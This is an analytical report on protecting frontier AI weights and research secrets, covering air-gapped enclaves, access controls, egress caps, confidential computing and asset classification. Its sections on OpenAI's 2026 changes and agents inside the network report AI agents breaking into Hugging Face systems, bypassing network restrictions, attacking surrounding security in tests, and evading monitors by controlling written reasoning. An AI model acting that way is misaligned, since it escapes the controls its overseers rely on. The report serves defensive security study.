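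Gladstone's Edouard and Jeremie Harris spent a year on their research and toured a large technology company's data centre with former US special forces. Interviewees described one attack in which thieves took intellectual property from an AI data centre, and another that could have shut a similar site for months if it had succeeded. The public version of their report names neither the companies nor the component under attack, so outsiders can't check either story. A former OpenAI researcher also described two weaknesses that could have let a state steal weights. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

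Much of the report concerns sabotage, which network isolation may do little to prevent. One attack costing about $20,000 could supposedly disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the method, but an air gap wouldn't stop the attack if it involves damaging a generator or a transformer.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a government programme that would isolate computing facilities but leave most researchers where they are. The US would first build small prototypes to run finished models. In an emergency, these could also house a model found after training to be critical to national security. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, owned by the government and run through partnerships with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doubts that companies will do this alone, because they would suffer only part of the harm from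 a compromised model, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

### Building early or adding the outer layer later

Supporters of whole-network isolation argue that a developer has to start years before it needs the protection. Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their draft to requirements that take a long time to meet. Shielded buildings need special construction. Chipmakers need years to add security features, and a developer can influence a chip's design only while the manufacturer is still working on it. Staff vetting is also slow, since a standard US government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers. The draft's goal is for a developer to be able to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which would be possible only if most of this work were already finished.

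Edouard Harris makes the same point about buildings. Perrigo reported his warning that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted". Nevo is less certain. His programme would begin by surveying existing government and commercial sites for any that engineers could upgrade.

The schedule is already tight. In May 2025 Thiergart wanted US laboratories to be able to deploy SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. The March 2026 draft gives a date of 2028 or 2029. It cites a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help. On that estimate, the laboratory the draft is designed for could exist in early 2027, and at the latest around the time the first facilities are ready. Amodei's forecast deserves some caution because his company is in the race, but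 the draft uses it to explain the urgency. The SL5 team has since begun prototyping, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

An advocate of tiering can accept most of this and still favor leaving the research network connected for now. The developer would build the enclave first and isolate the whole research network if the threat grows. The blog post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) describes how to prepare for an air gap that protects more than weights. A company could install extra network cables and leave them unplugged. It could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they use for work, to learn what an air gap would break. Disconnecting the network, which slows developers down, would come last.

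Nevo makes a similar case at national scale. He wants the tools for SL5 to be ready even if nobody deploys all of them immediately, and he argues that having them ready does not in itself slow AI progress.

The two camps are closer on timing than they first appear, because the SL5 draft also separates preparing for isolation from switching it on. They disagree more about how much to spend in advance. Cables and website logs are cheap, so a company that never needs them loses little, but shielded offices, vetted staff and custom chips are expensive whether or not anyone uses them. A developer that buys only the cheap items would not really be able to isolate its research within six months.

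Waiting to isolate the whole network also risks losses that can't be reversed later. If a spy copies a technique in 2027, closing the network in 2029 won't get it back. An intruder who entered while the network was open could still be there after the developer disconnects it, through altered hardware, hidden code or a recruited employee. To isolate the whole network safely at that point, the developer would have to rebuild on clean machines and vet its existing staff again, which is much more work than just disconnecting it.

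## The case for connected networks with strict controls

A developer can also keep its researchers and weights on a connected network and focus on controlling what happens there. OpenAI made an early case for this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI reasoned that a model must be online for people to use it, and that this exposes its weights to attack, so the company should secure the computers that hold them. Its six proposals included trusted hardware in AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) and stronger isolation between networks and between customers.

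That reasoning applies to models sold to the public. A model that a company uses only in-house can run without an internet connection, so the case for connecting it has to be that isolation would slow research.

In its strictest form, the design checks everyone who asks for the weights, runs only approved code near them, caps the data that can leave, and keeps the weights encrypted outside the chips that compute with them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its own controls as "defense in depth", a term for layering barriers so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. This works only if the barriers fail separately. If one administrator's account can approve access, raise the cap and release the decryption key, an attacker who takes over that account can bypass all three controls.

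### Checking every request

Office networks traditionally trusted any computer inside them. With zero-trust access, a request from a computer in the office goes through the same checks as one from a café.

Suppose a researcher wants to open a checkpoint to find out why a training run failed. She signs in with a physical security key, a small device that a fake login page can't copy. Software confirms that her laptop belongs to the company and has its security updates, then checks whether her job entitles her to that checkpoint. She gives a reason, and a second employee approves it. She can then use the checkpoint for a few hours, while the system logs what she does, before her access expires. To open any other file, she has to repeat the process.

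Anthropic applies most of these steps to its weights, including the security key, the written reason, the second person and the automatic expiry. OpenAI lists zero-trust architecture among the protections for its models. An older account, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, reported that an in-house tool, AccessManager, gave OpenAI's researchers narrow, temporary permissions and that several people had to approve access to unreleased weights.

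These checks keep an intruder who steals a password or gets onto one machine from moving straight on to the machines that hold weights. But an intruder who controls the researcher's laptop can wait until she has passed the checks and then act in her name. The second approval also adds little protection if colleagues approve one another's requests without reviewing them.

People who pass the checks are harder to guard against. Anthropic's security standard for these models, ASL-3, covers criminals, corporate spies and employees who have no route to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have access to those systems or can request it. The second approver makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop them. The standard also excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and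 about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing.

Checking people does little good if the software they run is hostile. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on company devices, which it says blocks less sophisticated malware. It requires cryptographic signatures on changes to code repositories that contain weights or security systems, and extra reviewers for some changes. Claude helps review the routine changes. Anthropic reports that these measures don't significantly slow its engineers, though it gives no figures. The measures leave far more room for quick experiments than the Weight Enclave would, because the enclave's chips would not run any unsigned code.

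### Capping what leaves

Anthropic describes its egress limit as more experimental than its other new controls. Like the Weight Enclave's cap, the limit relies on weight files being far larger than ordinary traffic.

To limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, engineers first find out what data leaves them and why. They then set a cap that ordinary work seldom reaches. Copying the weights at full speed would exceed the cap, and security systems can block the transfer. A thief can stay below the cap, but the theft then takes longer, which gives the security team more time to notice. The larger the model and the lower the cap, the more time they have.

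In May 2025 Anthropic expected eventually to limit outbound data rates enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's other security. The work had already improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because engineers had to trace how data left its internal systems.

Exceptions weaken a cap, because a thief can use the same route as an exempted backup job or transfer between data centres. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as remaining work. An intruder could also switch off Anthropic's cap by taking over the network software that reportedly enforces it.

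Anthropic's ASL-3 report says that the company may eventually have to restrict weights and other key assets to air-gapped networks, and it describes egress limits as a step towards that. This weakens the case for staying connected indefinitely but strengthens the case for starting with connected networks, since a company that has traced its outgoing data already knows much of what an air gap would break.

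The same report gives one of the few published figures on the burden of strict controls. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range that the company's standard anticipated. The figure does not include any time that researchers lose to security checks.

### Encrypting weights until the chip needs them

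Access checks and caps both assume that the developer still controls the servers. Confidential computing is meant to protect weights after an attacker has taken a server over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, sets out how it would work for inference:

1. Engineers write a small program that only loads and runs models. They let the other parties inspect its source code for leaks, and record a digital fingerprint of the finished program.
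2. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management service, which releases it only under set conditions. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
3. A server starts the program in a secure region of its processor. The hardware stops even the operating system from reading that region's memory, and debugging tools don't work there.
4. The hardware measures the program and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation. The statement includes a temporary public key.
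5. The key service checks the attestation against the fingerprint it expects. If they match, it uses the temporary public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only this secure region can read it.
6. The program decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out nothing except the answers.

Large models run mostly on accelerators, so those chips need protection too. In the simplest arrangement, the accelerator has its own secure region and holds the key, and the server's main processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read. Other systems decrypt the weights in the main processor's secure region and encrypt them again for the accelerator, so an attacker can target either chip's secure region. A developer can also connect an accelerator that has no secure region to the main processor's secure region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight" because the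 weights travel between the chips unencrypted.

Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data can't yet handle inference at this scale, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere, and the developer has to decide who controls the key. The most convenient option is the cloud provider's key service, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the rule about who gets the key. The developer could remove that risk by running a key service on its own machines, but it would have to build the service securely and connect to it over an outside network. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key created and kept inside the secure region. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is hard to build on some current systems, which give a secure region no permanent storage.

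If engineers replace the loading program because it has a flaw, they also have to revoke the old version's access to the key. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, which still passes attestation, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

For a research laboratory, the larger gap is that the white paper covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning or interpretability research. A model trained in the ordinary way exists unencrypted until someone prepares it for the secure region, and an insecure backup from that period would defeat the later protections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copy afterwards, or training in a secure region as well, though they leave the design of the second option to others. Confidential computing is therefore much better suited to running a finished model than to protecting the unreleased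 checkpoints that researchers change and examine every day.

### OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has given the fullest recent account of a laboratory tightening controls on a connected network. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

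OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its research workloads one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed further changes. Model-written code, other untrusted code, and software that an attacker could compromise through a model's outputs now have to run in a stronger sandbox, a confined environment with little access to the rest of the system. OpenAI also added network controls to isolate riskier workloads.

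Campus Technology reports that OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding successful behaviour. Other training and inference jobs could use tools without the same scrutiny. The new system covers more of these jobs. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.

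OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that monitors read the model's written reasoning whenever it acts as an agent, including in training, and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, and alerts that summon staff who can stop a job. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and at first only some employees had access.

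Many of these measures are meant mainly to contain a model, and only secondarily to stop theft. The two aims overlap, since a sandbox that keeps an agent off the internet also hinders an intruder who has taken over the agent. But OpenAI's account is better evidence of which controls a laboratory can add to a working research network than of how well that network would then resist a foreign intelligence service.

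It also shows that a connected network can be slow to work on. OpenAI kept its large reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, and at the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* concluded that containing more autonomous models may take substantial computing power and slow down training. Much of the delay came from adding controls after an incident, so a laboratory that had built them in from the start might have lost less time.

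### A year of work towards SL3

Laboratories choose and describe their own controls, which makes the controls hard to compare. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) offers a common list of 262 controls against 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the list so that a developer could adopt the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

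RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures. Many security teams already know it, and auditors can check a company against it. Much of this work is ordinary. For example, another RAND list of controls for weights includes keeping them on secure servers and off personal devices, encrypting them in storage and in transit, limiting access by job role, separating the systems that process them from the rest of the network, and controlling who enters the building.

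The timetable is the strongest practical argument for this approach. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims at 2028 or 2029, and a developer that waited for it would leave its weights exposed to much weaker attackers until then. The controls put in place now would also still be useful under SL5, because the draft builds on the same NIST catalogue and says that SL5 needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

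The cheaper measures also help protect research secrets, and RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow those at the lower insight security levels.

Public estimates already put frontier laboratories at roughly SL3, which seems inconsistent with a list that takes up to a year to adopt. If the estimates are right, laboratories would mainly use the list to prove what they have already done. The estimates were too high if a leading laboratory did need most of the year to adopt it.

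RAND wrote the list to defend against organised cybercrime and insider threats, so completing all 262 controls gives a developer no basis for claiming that it could withstand the most capable states. Against such states, RAND has proposed sealed inference centres, which give up most of the connectivity that this approach tries to keep.

### Chips that depend on the server around them

An advocate might hope that better hardware could close that gap by keeping weights safe even on a network that a state has penetrated, but the SL5 draft's doubts about current chips apply here. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor both to check code and to isolate memory, and suppliers promise no protection against physical attack.

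Both weaknesses matter when the attacker is a state. An attacker who breaks the main processor's protection may not have to defeat the accelerator's. The accelerator also has to hold the weights unencrypted while it computes, so someone with unsupervised physical access to the machine could try to extract them. RAND's recommendation for SL4 and SL5 requires protection against this kind of physical attack.

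Thiergart and colleagues would instead want an accelerator that controls its own memory and that the server can't override, even with full administrator rights. Before decrypting incoming data, the chip would cut off the server's access to the memory concerned, and it would encrypt the results before restoring access. Sensors would detect tampering and could trigger the erasure of secrets. Developers would test a sample of chips on delivery to confirm that these features work. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC already removes the need to trust the main processor, but it isn't a product that a laboratory can order in bulk. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

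Defenders of connected networks can reasonably reply that, even if protecting the weights depends on the main processor, a remote attacker who takes over the operating system still has to defeat a hardware barrier to reach them. Guards, locked racks and cameras can protect against some of the physical attacks that suppliers exclude. Isolation does not avoid the problem, because the Weight Enclave relies on the same accelerators, and today's chips do not meet its requirements either.

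The reply is weaker against a state that can bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery. In the Weight Enclave, such an attacker would also have to get past the shielded room, the two-person rule and a physical cap on outgoing data. A connected design depends more on the chip. Its operators could add a shielded room and a hardware cap, but that would mean building most of an enclave.

### Agents inside the network

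The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent got past a restriction on its network access. This happened after the August changes, so it is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of hardening can make a connected research network dependable.

Supporters of connected networks can reply that the design is meant to withstand the failure of individual controls. In the full design, an agent that got past one network rule would still need permission to open the weights, the key to decrypt them, and enough time to send them out under the cap on outgoing data. OpenAI could also point to the model's training. The company had built a simulated cyber evaluation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6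 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

That reply depends on somebody noticing when a control fails, and OpenAI's findings on this are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. It was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. OpenAI saw this mostly when it instructed the model to hide, and in its other tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company has since cautioned that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting.

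An air gap would have helped with the September failure, because an isolated network has no outside connections and so doesn't depend on a rule about them that an agent could get round. Monitoring would still be necessary, since an agent on an isolated network could corrupt an experiment or leave a flaw in the code it writes. Connected networks are at the greatest disadvantage when the attacker is a state, because its hackers would deliberately search for the same kind of loophole and try to keep the security team from finding out.

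## Which weights and research can be separated from the rest

Tiered isolation works only if a developer can decide, for each model, file and research result, whether it belongs in the enclave. The published frameworks leave that decision to the developer. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the capability threshold at which a model needs SL5 protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell companies to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Neither group offers a rule for deciding what goes in the enclave, but a developer can assemble one from their work and RAND's 2024 report.

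### A sorting test

Five questions settle most cases:

1. How much harm could someone do with a copy, both now and over the next few years?
2. How large is it, and would an egress limit slow its theft?
3. How many people need it for their work?
4. Do those people need the asset itself, or only answers from it?
5. How long will it stay valuable?

An asset can stay outside the enclave if a stolen copy would do little harm. An asset whose theft would be harmful suits the enclave when it is large, few people handle it, and everyone else needs only its outputs. It should also stay valuable for longer than it takes the developer to isolate it.

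An asset is hard to isolate if it is small, would do harm if stolen, and is needed by many of the staff. Its small size makes it easy to steal from an ordinary network, but moving it into the enclave means moving much of the staff in too. The developer then has to choose between dividing access into compartments and isolating the whole research network.

The fourth question matters most for keeping an enclave small. RAND judged in 2024 that most uses of weights don't require unrestricted access to the full file, so staff can work through software that makes copying difficult. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND expected better interfaces to resolve much of this disagreement.

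Research insights need a more detailed version of the test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to secure, and two more, transferability and shelf life, that affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Favours the enclave | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines | A prompt format that someone can explain in a few sentences |
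| Access | One small team uses it | Engineers and operations staff across the company need it |
| Medium | One code repository | Code, slides, chat messages and people's heads |
| Observability | A training trick that leaves no obvious trace in the model's behaviour | A feature that outsiders can notice and reverse-engineer |
| Transferability | It works across many models, chips and tasks | It helps with one narrow task |
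| Shelf life | Rivals are years from finding or surpassing it | Rivals will probably have it within weeks |

What outsiders can observe about a model matters most around its launch. They can sometimes work out part of its architecture from its benchmark results, answers and response times. A developer gains little by isolating a technique in an enclave if customers will be able to infer it a month later.

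### Eight assets

The table applies the test to common cases.

| Asset | Where it belongs | What goes wrong outside | What goes wrong inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased checkpoint | Inside | A thief gets the developer's best model before any customer does | Researchers wait for approved code whenever they want to examine it |
| Model served to the public | Outside, unless the service is restricted | A state steals a copy from a serving machine | Most customers can't reach it |
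| Archive copy | Inside | Staff forget about it, and it becomes the least guarded copy | Lost keys make it unreadable |
| Distilled model | Depends on its own capability | A thief gets much of the larger model's ability in a smaller file | Staff lose a cheap model for everyday work |
| Training code | Mostly outside | A rival learns how the developer trains its models | Most engineers have to work in the enclave |
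| List of failed experiments | Outside, in a compartment | A rival avoids the same dead ends | Colleagues repeat them |
| Interpretability data | Raw recordings inside, findings outside | A thief uses the recordings to reconstruct weights | Researchers can't explore the data freely |
| Evaluation logs | Transcripts inside, scores outside | A rival trains on the answers | Reviewers can't easily check how the model earned its score |

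The archive copy is the easiest to isolate because nobody works with it day to day. A developer still has to count its copies, because RAND warned that a thief can steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Losing the keys is also a danger, since RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any back-up method of recovering them.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is easier to steal because its file is smaller. Under the same limit on outbound data, a 100-gigabyte student could be copied out 50 times as fast as a five-terabyte teacher. The developer should run the same capability tests on both models and use the student's own results, not its size, to decide whether it can stay outside the enclave.

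Training code is a poor candidate for isolation because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, researchers often need broad access to training methods to apply and improve them. One compromise is to leave the general code outside the enclave and isolate the settings used to train the company's best model, such as its mix of training data. A spy could then learn how the company trains models in general without getting the exact recipe for that model.

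Failed experiments are easy to overlook, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "knowing what does not work" as part of an insight in their scheme for coding workshop discussions. They also give some indication of what such knowledge costs, using figures for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and tests of alternatives. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments, but it shows that a final run can be a small part of total spending.

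Interpretability data can be almost as sensitive as weights. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Many of the model's steps multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to give a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Someone with enough recorded pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent pairs are enough, apart from rounding errors. Reconstructing a whole model would take recordings from every layer, so a few examples in a research paper do little harm, but a large archive of recordings needs the same protection as the weights.

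Evaluation logs contain the model's answers, which Thiergart and colleagues count among the assets to protect, but safety staff still need to see some of these logs. A developer could release transcripts to them in small batches and make the copies expire, a measure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4 for working copies of sensitive data.

### Models that customers use online

It is hard to decide whether a model served to the public belongs in the enclave, because theft of its weights may be as dangerous as theft of any unreleased checkpoint, yet the developer has to run many copies on machines that answer requests from the internet. In 2024 RAND thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

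SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which drew on an interview with RAND's Sella Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, quoted a broader version of the claim, that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible". RAND's narrower wording does not rule out custom equipment, which RAND recommended developing. It proposed something like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that guards cryptographic keys, but with an interface built for machine learning. According to SecurityWeek, the necessary measures could take five years to put in place.

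RAND's SL5 benchmark lets production copies of a model stay connected, which greatly weakens the protection of any model on sale. Every copy contains the same weights, so isolating the master copy helps little if a spy can steal another from a serving machine.

Egress limits are also less effective for a busy service. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company's models produce a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes of text per token, that is four terabytes a day, as much data as a large weight file, so a limit on total output that allowed normal traffic would not stop a theft. If 1,000 servers share the traffic equally, the company can cap each one at about four gigabytes a day. A thief would then need about 1,000 days to copy a four-terabyte model through one server, but only a day if they controlled all of them.

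Since 2024, sources have claimed only partial progress. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts still think today's commercial products and practices can't defend internet-connected systems against states. Its wording is so close to RAND's that this may not be an independent judgement. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic explains how confidential computing could protect a model as well as its users' data, but it sets out design principles and does not report how a working service held up against a state.

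RAND went furthest in 2026, claiming that developers could already build sealed inference centres to SL5. But such centres lack most of the connectivity that a public service needs, so they could serve only a few selected customers. The SL5 draft's air-gapped network doesn't need that connectivity because it supports only internal use.

None of this is evidence that a developer can offer a frontier model to the public over the internet and keep the strongest states from stealing it. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, so those attackers may also become able to steal it.

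A developer should treat a public launch as a decision to expose the weights to theft by a leading state. If that risk is too high, the developer could delay the launch, sell a weaker model and keep the best one for internal use, or serve a few customers from a sealed data centre. Letting a customer run the model on its own machines adds another risk, because the safety of the weights then also depends on the customer's security. After any launch, the enclave can still protect the next model's checkpoints.

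### What weights reveal about research

Weights and research are hard to sort separately because a weight file contains traces of the methods used to make it. The size and arrangement of its tables can show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. In some models, they also show that the designers split the work among many specialised sub-networks. RAND expected that a thief might be able to infer the architecture this way. Other methods leave much less evidence, so a thief would struggle to learn from the weights how the developer cleaned its data or which designs it tried and abandoned.

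Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore want a developer to reach a suitable security level for its weights before it aims for a given level for its insights. If a company guards its architecture documents at ISL4 but keeps the weights on lightly protected servers, someone who steals the weights could learn part of what the documents contain.

A developer has to consider what a model's weights reveal as well as what the model can do. Suppose a developer tests a new architecture on a small model that can't do anything dangerous. The model can stay outside the enclave under the capability test, but its weights may reveal the architecture planned for the next frontier model. If the architecture is the valuable part, the small model belongs inside until the design becomes public.

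An in-house coding assistant trained on the company's internal code can also hold research secrets in its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controls, from ISL2 upwards, on the use of insights as training data.

### One insight in several forms

Weights start out as a file, but a training method usually exists in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore decline to assign security measures by type of insight. Their security levels instead specify what the whole organisation needs to resist a given class of attacker. A list of measures by type of insight would be incomplete and could mislead companies. For example, a company could fully follow a rule to keep the code for a training recipe on an isolated server while the same recipe sat in a planning document and in the heads of a dozen employees.

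According to The Cipher Brief, a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details about the design of its AI systems. An enclave for code would not have kept those details out of chat.

Tiering is of limited use for research because a developer can't isolate an insight just by moving a file. It also has to find the other copies, change where people discuss the work, and restrict the people who already know the insight. What staff remember when they leave the enclave is a separate problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult and possibly infeasible, but they still want companies to centralise as much as they can.

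Research is much easier to isolate if it starts inside the enclave. If three researchers have an idea and write it down only there, the enclave holds every record of it. Once the idea has been discussed for six months in shared documents and team meetings, moving the code inside protects only later improvements. A company that wants to isolate research should therefore choose sensitive projects before they begin, even though it will sometimes misjudge which ones matter.

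### Drawing compartments

If too many people need an insight to keep it inside the enclave, the developer can divide it into parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing boundaries according to who needs the information and what form it takes, with tighter limits around techniques that transfer easily or stay valuable for years. A developer might separate new architectures from data processing, research prototypes from production systems, current capabilities from future plans, or general improvements from techniques that apply to dangerous capabilities. These divisions are meant to limit what a thief gets from one break-in and how many people know the complete method.

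In the worked example, the training team at a fictional company, FrontierOrg, has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and an employee downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company has good passwords and logging, but any employee can still open the recipe. At ISL2, her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends her only a summary of how the savings vary with the data. The leader could still send more, because only their own good judgement limits what they share.

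At ISL3, the company gives each compartment a codeword, makes staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for it, and logs every transfer. When a member of the training compartment writes a summary for a colleague on another team, the monitoring system raises an alert because the two teams have not exchanged information before. ISL4 adds approval by two people, a hidden marker that identifies the colleague's copy, and separate encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of her team's servers still can't read the training recipe. The operating system also tracks any document she makes from the summary.

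At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in the training compartment. Her request goes through administrators who can't see technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary in a secure area, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive. A spy would have to break into each compartment or recruit someone in each.

From ISL2 onwards, the company protects the recipe by giving Dr Chen only an answer drawn from it. She never needed the recipe itself, so this applies the fourth question of the sorting test to research. In the same way, a small group could keep a flagship recipe in the enclave while other teams use conclusions drawn from it.

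However, this invented example makes the task fairly easy, because one summary answers her question. In practice she might ask ten more questions, and the combined answers could reveal much of the recipe. The summary's author also has to know which details matter to her, which is hard if neither may describe their work to the other. Compartments suit research with stable boundaries better than early projects whose members don't yet know which results they will need to combine.

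### When an asset changes category

Release can immediately change an asset's classification, depending on the kind of release. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. If the developer only sells access to the model through an online service, the weights are still secret and worth protecting, although a state may now find them easier to steal.

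A developer has little reason to keep a training technique isolated once a rival has published it. Model weights can remain dangerous after they lose their commercial value, because a model that can help an amateur build a weapon keeps that ability when a better model appears. Developers should therefore judge the harm that weights could cause separately from their competitive value.

A model can also turn out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Testers may have missed a capability, or someone may find a better way to use the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, prompting techniques and software that lets a model use tools can cheaply improve an existing model. A model that passed its tests in January could therefore cross the threshold in June without any change to its original weights. The developer needs to repeat its tests when such techniques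 improve, not just when it trains a new model.

A developer can quickly move an asset out of the enclave, but may be unable to fully secure one by moving it in, because staff may already have copied the file to other machines or a spy may have stolen it. RAND suggested that a developer could protect potentially risky models by default if nobody has assessed them. Under that rule, a new frontier model would start in the enclave and leave only after testing. If the model turns out not to need protection, the developer has lost only some time, whereas a model wrongly left outside may be stolen before the developer notices the error.

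When a developer changes a file's label, it also has to change what people and machines can do with the file. This means finding every copy, replacing keys, updating access lists and dealing with derived files such as summaries and distilled models. NIST guidance, reproduced in a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, recommends trustworthy mechanisms for reassigning security labels. Without them, an attacker could steal a protected file by getting it relabeled as no longer sensitive.

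### Who should decide

Nobody in a company is well placed to classify its assets alone. Researchers know best what a technique is worth, but they have to work under the restrictions. Product managers want to release models, and security staff may not be able to distinguish a valuable training trick from a routine one. RAND warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its company, and wanted policymakers to be able to discuss such choices with developers.

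A sensible arrangement would have researchers explain what a rival could do with an asset, evaluators report what a model can do, and a security officer outside the product team make the decision. RAND's SL4 benchmark already calls for a security team that other departments can't force to compromise. Any one of these people could order an asset into the enclave immediately, but moving it out would require all of them to agree. For the most dangerous models, an outside reviewer should also have to agree, because the company profits from a looser classification.

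These rules would tend to fill the enclave over time, because employees risk blame for moving an asset out too early but not for leaving it inside. Review dates can counter this. A research insight could leave automatically after a year, when rivals will often have caught up, unless somebody argues for keeping it inside. Weights above the danger threshold should stay inside until new tests or a deliberate decision to release the model justify moving them.

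## What can leave through the enclave's permitted output

An enclave is useful only if something can leave it, such as a test score, a piece of code or an answer to a colleague's question. A thief who gets inside can try to use the same route. How long the theft takes follows from a short formula:

time to remove a file = size of the file ÷ usable outbound rate

A model the size of Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte per parameter, the file contains 8.4 trillion bits. If the enclave caps output at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second and a thief can use all of it, copying the file takes 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days. At 10 kilobits per second, it takes about 27 years.

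The table applies the same formula to other things that might leave.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Time at 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model | 1.05 TB | 97 days | 27 years |
| A smaller model distilled from it | 100 GB | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| A million answers of 1,000 tokens each | 2 GB | 4.4 hours | 19 days |
| Transcripts of a 10,000-question evaluation | 100 MB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
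| A research note | 100 kB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |

No workable cap on the enclave's output rate would protect the note. For the note to take a year to leave, the developer would have to limit output to one bit every 40 seconds.

### Choosing the rate

The SL5 draft gives no figure for the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list the specific bandwidth threshold among their open questions. They also repeat a NIST requirement to test whether data can get out, but don't say how often a developer should run the test.

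A developer can also use the formula to set a cap on output. If it wants a thief to need at least two years, it divides 8.4 trillion bits by the number of seconds in two years, which gives about 133 kilobits per second. That cap has to cover all output channels combined. If the developer runs the same model in two enclaves and allows each of them 133 kilobits per second, a thief who controls both needs only one year.

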